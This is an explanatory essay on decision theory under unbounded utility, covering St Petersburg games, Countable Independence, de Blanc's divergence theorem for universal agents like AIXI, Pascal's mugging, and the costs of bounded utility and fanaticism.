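The agent predicts that it would swap after listening. It prefers A − $50 to B − $100, so it pays $50 to avoid listening. But if it had listened and kept A's payment, it would have been exactly $50 richer, however the coins landed. Buchak's agent also paid to avoid free information, but it violated the sure-thing principle in ordinary gambles, whereas this agent maximizes expected utility whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes.

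The argument also works if the agent prefers A or B to the other, because the trader can start by giving it the one it prefers. A resolute agent could listen and keep A's payment, but it might then have to settle for $2 instead of a ticket that it values above any finite sum. Russell and Isaacs think that an agent who does this has stopped letting decision theory guide its later choices.

### The principles that the agent violates

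Savage's sure-thing principle covers questions with finitely many possible answers. The Countable Sure Thing Principle extends it to questions with an infinite list of answers, each with a positive probability. Under the extended principle, option X is at least as good as option Y overall if it is at least as good given every answer, and X is better overall if it is also better given some answer.

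The agent's preferences between the two tickets violate this principle. Whatever A pays, the agent would rather have B, so B must be better than A. But whatever B pays, the agent would rather have A, so A must also be better than B.

Countable Independence expresses the same idea for mixtures with known probabilities. If we replace each part of a mixture with something at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good as the old one. If some part with a positive probability gets better, the whole mixture gets better. No gamble can then be better than every one of its own outcomes, as the St Petersburg game shows:

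1. The game is a mixture of sure payments: $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. It is also a mixture of copies of itself. Playing the game with probability 1/2, playing it with probability 1/4, and so on, amounts to playing it for sure.
3. The game is better than $2, better than $4, and better than every other payment, so each part of the second mixture is better than the matching part of the first.
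4. Countable Independence therefore makes the second mixture better than the first. But both are the same game, so the game would be better than itself.

Using infinite numbers does not solve the problem. Anything better than every finite sum is also better than the game, because the game always pays a finite sum. So no outcome, finite or infinite, can be exactly as good as the game.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for accepting the finite principles support the infinite ones equally well. An agent should not choose a dominated plan merely because it will learn something, should not pay to avoid free information, and should take advice from a friend who has the same beliefs and desires but knows more. A friend who has seen A's result will always recommend swapping A for B less $100, but before learning the result, the agent would rather not follow that advice. None of these reasons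 depends on there being a finite list of things the agent might learn, and someone about to look out of a window has no such list.

This argument is conditional. Buchak, who rejects the finite sure-thing principle, has no reason to accept the infinite one. The argument is aimed at people who defend expected utility theory with money pumps and the value of information, and then apply it with unlimited utility.

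### Savage's axioms already limit utility

Savage's 1954 axioms imply bounded utility, although Savage had not foreseen this. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) recounts that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered it later. Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar set of axioms.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the result to two features of Savage's theory. The possible states of the world can be divided into infinitely many events, none of which the agent can ignore, and the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states. If utility had no upper limit, some of those assignments would be St Petersburg games.

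A contradiction then follows from one of Savage's axioms, under which one option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every possible outcome of the other. Suppose an improved version of the St Petersburg game pays $4 instead of $2 if the first toss lands heads. The sure-thing principle implies that the improved version is better than the original. But the original is better than any finite sum, and so better than everything the improved version can pay. Savage's axiom therefore implies that the original is at least as good as the improved version. The same argument with losses in place of gains shows that utility has a lower limit too.

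This shows that Savage's axioms are inconsistent with unlimited utility, but not which of the two to reject. Russell and Isaacs's trade gives a reason to keep the axioms, because it illustrates what happens to an agent that violates a principle of this kind.

### When identical chances have different values

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, find a conflict that does not involve learning. They use Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherence, in which an agent names a fair price for each gamble. The prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

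Let Z be the St Petersburg game, and toss one extra fair coin. Gambles X and Y depend on both the extra coin and the toss on which Z's first head comes:

| Gamble | Extra coin | First head on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | either | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| X | heads | $4 | $8 | $16 |
| X | tails | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Y | heads | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Y | tails | $4 | $8 | $16 |

The gambles X, Y and Z each offer a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. But X and Y together always pay $2 more than two Z tickets, so the fair prices for exchanging Z for X and Z for Y must add up to $2. An agent that treats the two sides of the extra coin alike must therefore value X and Y at $1 more than Z each, even though all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

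Suppose an agent insists that X, Y and Z are equally good. It owns X and Y, and someone offers it a Z ticket plus 50 cents in exchange for each. Both offers look favourable separately, but accepting both leaves the agent with $1 less than before, however the coins land. The agent can avoid this loss by comparing everything it would own before and after, as Buchak advised Jacob to do with his two bookmakers. It then gives up de Finetti's assumption that bets acceptable separately are also acceptable together.

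Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the conflict can also arise for a gamble with a finite expected value. A fair coin takes an average of two tosses to land heads, but coherence allows an agent to value a payment of $1 per toss at more than $2. An agent that does so must also value some gambles differently even though they offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

### Improving a gamble into itself

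In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022) gives a proof that does not assume a utility function or even complete or transitive preferences. The proof needs only an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. For an agent that values every dollar equally, an endless series of cash prizes that triple each time is one example.

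| Probability in gamble G | Outcome | Something better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | a coin flip for $1 |
| 1/4 | $1 | a coin flip for $3 |
| 1/8 | $3 | a coin flip for $9 |
| 1/16 | $9 | a coin flip for $27 |

The table continues in the same way. Replacing each outcome with the coin flip beside it improves every part of G, so by Countable Independence it should improve G as a whole. But the new gamble is identical to G, since it gives a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of $1, a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of $3, and so on, with the remaining 1/2 chance of nothing.

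Christiano gets a stronger result when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a gamble gains $1 with probability 1/2, loses $3 with probability 1/4, gains $9 with probability 1/8, loses $27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we group the outcomes in pairs, starting with the first, every pair is worth less than nothing. For example, given that the result is in the first pair, the agent has a 2/3 chance of gaining $1 and a 1/3 chance of losing $3, which is worth −33 cents. But if we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it, the first gain and every pair are worth more than nothing.

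The whole gamble consists entirely of bad parts or of good parts, depending on how we divide it. This violates the principle that a random choice among gambles that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and likewise for gambles that are all better. The principle is weaker than Countable Independence, and Goodsell's complete rankings must violate it too. Christiano at first found it hard to think of a more fundamental axiom to give up, but later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up this one.

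### Ranking fewer gambles

All these arguments need gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Several readers of Christiano's post replied that an agent could keep unlimited utility if it considered only finite mixtures. In the strictest version of this proposal, every gamble has finitely many outcomes. Countable Independence then adds nothing to ordinary Independence, and nobody can construct a St Petersburg game.

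Christiano objects that this gives up much of what unlimited utility was supposed to mean. Even if each decision has only finitely many outcomes, a person may face any of infinitely many decisions during their life, so their parents, who influence how they will choose, seem to face infinitely many possible outcomes. Christiano thinks that someone committed to unlimited utility would do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but does not offer a replacement.

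A less strict version allows infinitely many outcomes as long as the probabilities of extreme ones fall fast enough to keep expected utility finite. Wakker had already worked out such a theory. It covers, for example, the normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value but has a finite average.

Because the axioms cannot mention expected utility, Wakker picks out the right gambles with a condition on preferences called truncation-continuity. If a gamble is better than some gamble with finitely many outcomes, it must remain better when we cap its gains at some high enough level. If it is worse, it must remain worse when we cut off its losses at some low enough level.

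The Pasadena game fails this test. Suppose an agent with linear utility finds the game as good as a sure $1, and so better than a sure 50 cents. Capping its gains at any level makes it worse than any sure sum, because its expected losses are still infinite. The St Petersburg game passes, because with a high enough cap it is still better than any given gamble with finitely many outcomes. Wakker's general theorem excludes the St Petersburg game by another condition, that every gamble must be exactly as good as some gamble with finitely many outcomes.

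Wakker makes Savage's axioms compatible with unlimited utility by dropping only completeness, the requirement that the agent rank every possible option. Wakker considers this the most questionable axiom in decision theory. Without it, the agent can rank each payment in the St Petersburg game but not the game itself. The theory therefore provides no guidance to an agent that thinks it might really face such a game.

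*Utility need not be bounded*, another LessWrong post, proposes a similar revision that admits the St Petersburg game but excludes versions in which gains and losses alternate. One reader objected that some people assign positive probability to the excluded games and have preferences about them. The author replied that those preferences would violate Savage's axioms too. Admitting the St Petersburg game also brings back the trade with tickets A and B, unless the agent treats all games of infinite value as equal, in which case it does not mind losing $100 for certain.

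### Infinite value without endless growth

In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) keeps Countable Independence and drops Continuity instead. An outcome's utility is then a sequence of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected value for the first number. If the two gambles are equal on that, it compares the expected values of the second number, and so on.

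In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she ranks gambles by the chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. She prefers a 1% chance of the aquarium and a 99% chance of staying at home to a sure trip to the park. She also prefers a 50% chance of the aquarium and a 50% chance of the park to a 50% chance of the aquarium, a 20% chance of the park and a 30% chance of staying at home.

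Maggie violates Continuity, because no mixture of the aquarium and home is exactly as good as the park. But she satisfies Countable Independence. Russell proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy that axiom if and only if sequences of this kind can represent them. If we add Continuity, the sequences reduce to single numbers, and the result is ordinary bounded utility.

Infinite value is therefore possible, but Russell and Isaacs prove that Countable Independence rules out any infinite series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from the same starting point. Under the same principle, an agent may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but it may not give each later day absolute priority over the one before. Russell's theory therefore does not help someone who wants every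 additional year of life, or every additional life saved, to count equally without limit.

### Infinite series of trades

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends unlimited utility by denying that losses in infinite cases show irrationality. One of its examples, from the philosopher Vann McGee, is an endless series of bets on when a fair coin will first land tails.

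| Bet | First tail on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | 0 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | 0 | $0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$46 | $0.03125 |
| All bets in the series | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 5 wins $93 if the first tail comes on toss 5, and later bets follow the same pattern. Every bet is favourable, and the first n bets together have an expected value that approaches $2 as n grows. But someone who takes them all is certain to lose $1.

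Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Whatever else she takes, taking any given piece gives her more apple and does not affect whether she is expelled. If she follows this reasoning for each piece, she takes them all and is expelled. Her utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple, so unlimited utility cannot be the cause of the problem.

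Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete plans. No plan is best, because she could always add another piece to a finite selection, but many plans are better than taking everything. By the same reasoning, a bettor should accept some finite number of the bets.

If Eve instead decides about one piece at a time and cannot influence her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take each piece, and so is expelled. They attribute this to her inability to bind herself to a plan.

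An example with two friends who will share their winnings illustrates the value of a binding agreement. Each friend learns the value of a different one of two lottery tickets, and may then pay a cent to receive the other ticket's value minus the value they learned. The lottery is set up so that, whatever one ticket is worth, the other has an expected value at least a seventh higher, so both friends pay. Their gains and losses cancel out, and together they lose the two cents. Both can foresee this, but without a binding agreement each still has a reason to pay.

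Russell and Isaacs reply that Eve's problem differs from their own. Eve has infinitely many plans, each worse than some other, so any choice is open to criticism. The owner of ticket A has only three plans, and neither of the other two dominates keeping A's payment after hearing the news.

The point about binding oneself applies to the ticket owner, but it doesn't depend on infinity. If being unable to bind oneself excuses a foreseeable loss here, it also excuses the losses in money pumps that involve only a few ordinary trades. This defense of unlimited utility by Arntzenius and colleagues therefore weakens a main argument for Independence, and with it the case for maximizing expected utility.

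People who accept unlimited utility still have a strong motive for doing so. They imagine a Methuselah who prefers any chance of a longer life, however small, to a sure dollar, if the extra life would be long enough. These preferences seem coherent to them and to Russell and Isaacs. But with these preferences, Methuselah would prefer some gamble over lifespans to every lifespan it could give him, and he would pay not to learn its result. Russell and Isaacs find the case for Countable Independence strong, but say they are "not sure what to think" about preferences like his.

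## Does expected utility exist for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis?

Unlimited utility conflicts with Countable Independence only when gambles have infinitely many outcomes, and Wakker's theory avoids the conflict by not ranking the gambles that cause it. This omission matters little for an agent that never faces such a gamble, but an agent that gives some probability to every computable explanation of its experience faces one in every choice.

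### Complexity priors and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of data without knowing what produces it. Each computer program is a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, but every computable hypothesis gets some. The prior probability of some data is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe it as the chance that a universal computer prints the data when coin tosses supply its program.

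Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built an ideal agent called AIXI on this idea. In each cycle AIXI acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats every program q that could be running the environment as a hypothesis, and follows the policy with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that the policy would earn in environment q over a lifetime of m cycles. No computer can run AIXI, because its values are uncomputable. Hutter offers it as a definition of what an intelligent agent should do.

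### De Blanc's theorem

Suppose such an agent has a utility function without an upper limit in place of the sum of rewards. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and some computable rule states a minimum for each of these probabilities.
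- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- For any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that number.

In a simple case, an agent's utility is the number that a screen will show tomorrow. Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to describe everything except this number, which is written as a tower of powers of ten, plus 10 bits for each ten in the tower.

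| Number on the screen | Program length | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 bits | about 10^(−303) |
| 10^10 | 1,020 bits | about 10^(−297) |
| 10^(10^10) | 1,030 bits | about 10^9,999,999,690 |

Every number in the table is finite, but the products soon grow without limit, so the sum has no finite value.

A prior that penalized length more steeply could outweigh these towers, but De Blanc's proof shows that no computable penalty on programs is steep enough. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. This sequence resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, and for every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose instead that f(n) were at least B(n) for every n. Then a program could compute its own position p in the list and print f(p) + 1. B(p) is at least as large as anything program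 p prints, so B(p) would exceed f(p), a contradiction. If f fell short for only finitely many n, adding a constant to it would lead to the same contradiction.

An environment can reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, then run the program that prints B(n) and put the result on the screen. The agent's prior gives this environment at least some computable minimum probability, so the reciprocal of that probability is at most some computable function of n. B(n) exceeds that function for infinitely many n. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an earlier and simpler version, concluded that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities for such an agent if and only if it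 is bounded.

The agent then cannot use expected utility to choose between two actions, since neither has a finite value. Colyvan's rule of subtracting payoffs state by state does not help. Some environments show the huge number only if the agent presses the left button, and others only if it presses the right one, so by the same construction, infinitely many terms favour each button by at least 1.

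Collecting more data does not help either. Every environment in the proof agrees with the whole history so far, so its probability can only rise as the data eliminate other hypotheses. Even after the screen has shown 7 every day for a million days, the data do not rule out programs that print a million 7s and then something enormous.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could care about the world instead of its perceptions, though the sum might still diverge. It could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, the utility of a history could be the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra unit of utility then takes an extra bit, which halves the weight, so the sum converges. But this would be a strange way to value lives. A typical number with 1,000 digits takes over 3,000 bits to specify,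 while a tower of a trillion tens takes far fewer, so the agent would rather save the smaller number of people.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed a variant of the problem with de Blanc in 2006, turned it into a story. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated operations. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. The fourth arrow makes the number far larger but adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes it. Even if the chance that the threat is real were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying the number of people by that chance would still give an enormous number.

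Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The philosopher Blaise Pascal values every happy day equally, and the money in his wallet is worth one such day to him. When the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that a larger promise is less likely to be kept. But he then puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

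Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the difficulty. In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013), he says he would put the chance of meeting such a being below one in 10^18, which is already low enough to refuse. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives can be refused if the full hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to describe, because its weight is then below 10^(−100). To refuse a promise of 10^(10^100) lives for the same reason, the hypothesis would have to take more than 10^100 bits to describe, and it plainly takes far fewer.

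Several readers replied that paying might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. The mugger's words are at least slight evidence for one possibility over the other, and any difference between the probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

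Someone who accepts this reasoning can at least pay the five dollars. The LessWrong post *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that an agent whose expected utility diverges can't reach even that decision, because the calculation gives it no answer. The mugger's threat is one term in the sum, and a threat with one more up-arrow in its number would outweigh it.

### Penalizing computing time

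One repair is to give less weight to hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Filan and colleagues study a prior that divides each program's weight by the time the program takes to print the data. Under this prior, data that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Suppose that simulating n people takes at least n steps and that the data include the result of each simulation. Then a world with n simulated people has a probability of at most 1/n.

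This keeps any one threat from dominating, but it does not guarantee a finite sum. In a St Petersburg game with prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on, the chance of winning at least n dollars is also never more than 1/n, yet the expected value is infinite. The penalty also works only if large utilities take a lot of computation to produce. A program can print the symbols "3↑↑↑↑3" in a few steps, so the penalty does not protect an agent that cares about the number on a screen.

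Yudkowsky worries instead that the penalty could make the agent believe falsehoods. Painting the galaxies on a backdrop would take less computation than simulating them, so the agent might conclude that they are painted. Filan and colleagues prove that their prior still predicts well. If a program can compute a sequence in a time that grows no faster than some power of the sequence's length, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of that length. But this result concerns only what the agent will observe. A perfect backdrop would look the same as real galaxies, so the agent could predict its observations well and still be badly wrong about how many people live in those galaxies.

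### Hanson's penalty

A cruder repair is to lower the probability of any hypothesis in which a great deal is at stake. Yudkowsky objects that high stakes do not make a hypothesis less likely. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not assume that ignition was unlikely just because it would kill everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson offered a better reason for a penalty. If n people exist, only a few of them can have sole control over what happens to the rest, so someone picked at random has roughly a 1/n chance of being one of those few. If the agent's prior chance of being able to save n people falls in proportion to 1/n, then n cancels out of the expected number saved, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

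Yudkowsky tested this proposal by imagining a mugger who offers to save 10^(10^100) people and then tears open the sky as proof. An agent that began with a probability of one in 10^(10^100) would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to believe the offer, which is more than human senses could supply. It would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

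The agent might still act sensibly. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected number of lives saved rises to about a billion, and the agent pays even though it remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", but he knows of no better prior. The difficulty does not arise for numbers on the scale of the known universe. He puts the prior chance that the humans who have lived so far control the fate of 10^80 future centuries of life at about 10^(−68), which about 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome.

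Hanson's penalty does not make the sum converge by itself. A 1/n chance of saving n people, a 1/(n + 1) chance of saving n + 1, and so on each add one expected life, without end. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with Solomonoff's weights, so that a hypothesis about n people contributes

n × (1/n) × 2^(−length) = 2^(−length)

and all the contributions together come to at most one life. This escapes de Blanc's theorem because the probabilities now shrink as fast as the numbers grow, so no computable rule can state a minimum for them.

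The penalty depends on counting people who might have been in the agent's position, so a mugger can avoid it by threatening something else. One reader of the 2007 post suggested a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, and *tactics against antipascal mugging* suggests one person who suffers with enormous intensity. Wei Dai, another reader, asked about a mugger who claims to be the only person with such powers and to know that there is just one copy of the agent. A short program can describe that situation, and Solomonoff's prior depends only on the program's length, not on how unusual the agent's position would be. Accepting Hanson's argument therefore means replacing Solomonoff's prior, and the replacement protects the agent only from threats that involve many people.

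### Limiting the utility instead

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. If every history has a utility between 0 and 1, as in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the weighted sum cannot exceed the sum of the weights, so it always converges. If losing five dollars lowers the agent's utility by a billionth, no threat with a probability below one in a billion can make it pay.

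AIXI is already protected in this way, because it has finitely many possible rewards and a finite lifetime, which limit its total reward. Hutter made the lifetime finite mainly because the total might otherwise have no limit. Other versions let the agent live forever but discount later rewards so that the total stays finite.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. Their agent can have any continuous utility function over histories, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as closely as one likes. Because they allow only finitely many actions and perceptions, such a function must be bounded. If it were unbounded, it would still be unbounded after at least one of the possible first steps, then after at least one of the possible second steps, and so on. Following those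 steps forever would give a history whose utility no initial part narrows down, which contradicts continuity.

A bounded utility function ensures that expected utilities exist, but it does not ensure that any policy is best. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. No policy can earn more than 1, but pressing one cycle later always earns more and never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. Requiring the utility function to be continuous as well rules out this case, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy then exists.

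They also deal with a gap in Solomonoff's prior. Some programs stop printing, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance about what comes next. In the second case, Wyeth and Hutter assign it to the worst possible continuation. The calculation has the same form as Buchak's, since it starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement times the probability that the agent can count on.

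The two readings can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t). Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives.

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
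|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that expects to die avoids action 2, while one that is merely ignorant prefers it because even the worst continuation yields 1 in every cycle. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

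## What does it cost to put a limit on utility?

A bounded utility function protects an agent from infinite and undefined expected utilities, and it lets the agent satisfy Countable Independence. But it leads to some choices that look unreasonable.

### Building the function

Let utility be arctan(x/s), where x is the amount of some good, such as the number of lives saved, and s is a fixed positive number. This utility always rises with x, so it ranks sure outcomes exactly as x does. However, it always stays between −π/2 and π/2, so the expected utility of any gamble does too. Every gamble therefore has a finite expected utility, including the St Petersburg game and Menger's version of it, in which the payoffs grow faster.

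The function 1 − e^(−x/s), which has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), also preserves the ranking of sure outcomes, but it has no lower limit, so a gamble can be infinitely bad. Its mirror image, e^(x/s) − 1, has a lower limit but no upper one, so a gamble can be infinitely good.

The number s determines how large the stakes must be before the agent becomes cautious. With the arctangent, a coin flip between nothing and some prize is always worth less than a guaranteed payment of s, however large the prize.

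| Coin flip between nothing and saving | Worth for certain if s is 1,000 lives | If s is 1 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives | 49.9 lives | 50 lives |
| 10,000 lives | 905 lives | 5,000 lives |
| 1 million lives | 999 lives | 500,000 lives |
| any number of lives | less than 1,000 lives | less than 1 billion lives |

The axioms that imply a limit do not determine s, so the agent or its designer has to choose it.

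### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

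| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worthwhile, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call an agent reckless if it would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one (other philosophers call this fanaticism), and timid if at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. An agent that is neither must prefer each ticket to the one before it but not the last ticket to the first, which violates transitivity.

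An expected utility maximizer is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any chance p, some prize has more than 1/p times the utility of the sure good. If utility has an upper limit, the agent is timid. With an arctangent utility function and an s of one million years, the agent accepts nine trades and stops with a 99.1% chance of a billion years. A billion years already has 99.94% of the maximum utility, so no longer life could make up for another 0.1% cut in the chance. With an s of 100 years, the agent stops after five trades.

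There are two ways to justify the limit. The first is that value itself has a limit, as the philosopher Bernard Williams argued for extra years of one's own life. This is harder to believe about other people's lives, since helping a million people seems a million times as good as helping one. The second is that value has no limit but the agent is extremely averse to risking it. Buchak's theory does not support this, because it values a chance p of a prize y at r(p) × u(y), which can still grow without limit if u does.

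### Caution near the limit

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity looks worse when the prize is unlikely anyway, even if refusing to risk a billion years of life may seem sensible. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organizers could change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. A second change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, and so on. Each change multiplies the lives saved by ten in almost every winning case and, at worst, saves one fewer life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent with the arctangent utility function and an s of 15 lives prefers the original raffle, so it must hold that at least one change was not an improvement. With a larger s, the same problem arises for larger numbers of lives.

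A fair coin settles each of the following two gambles, also from Beckstead and Thomas:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the agent chooses A, giving up nearly all the happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery. How close it must be depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose s is a million years and a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−x/s) then chooses A. An agent with the arctangent, which levels off much more slowly, chooses B, but it would choose A if the smaller prize were 10^20 years, so a slower curve has the same problem at larger prizes.

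Near a lower limit, the agent seeks risk instead. With the arctangent and the same s, it would rather face a 50% chance of 10^80 years of misery than accept slightly more than a million years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

Leaving out the lower limit leads to the opposite extreme, negative fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is worse than any given sure loss. For example, with utility 1 − e^(−x/s) and the same s, the agent would accept a million years of misery for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of 29 million years of it.

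### What happened in ancient Egypt

An agent that cares about the whole world has to apply its utility function to all the good in the world, including good it cannot affect. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) raises an objection to this that philosophers first used against the view that we should maximize average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

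Suppose utility is the arctangent of the number of good lives in all of history, counted in millions. One policy will add a million good lives, and another has a 50% chance of adding 3 million.

| Other good lives in history | Expected utility of a sure 1 million | Expected utility of a 50% chance of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.785 | 0.625 |
| 10 million | 1.4801 | 1.4826 |

The agent prefers the sure million if there are no other good lives. If 10 million people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, it prefers the gamble, because the arctangent is almost straight between 10 and 13 million. Neither policy affects the Egyptians, yet the agent would have to study their history before it could choose.

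In a more extreme case from Beckstead and Thomas, another galaxy contains n good lives with probability p, whatever the agent does. The first option creates n lives here with a far smaller probability q, and only if the other galaxy is empty. The second creates a trillion times as many lives here with probability p, but only if the other galaxy has its n lives. The first option gives a p + q chance that at least n lives exist somewhere, while the second gives a p chance of a far larger number. For some values of n, p and q, a timid agent will not prefer the second option, although it is far more likely to create lives and would create a trillion times as many.

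Bounded utility can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. If the recorded history is true, total utility is already close to its limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore prefer a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the terrible past was real.

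The CARA function avoids the problem with Egypt if the agent knows how many people lived there, because adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes a choice. But it has no lower limit, so the agent is a negative fanatic.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism. His main example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain and spending it on research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. A fanatic must fund the research, however small the chance is.

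Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities, because people often treat even a 1% chance as if it were zero. In one study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

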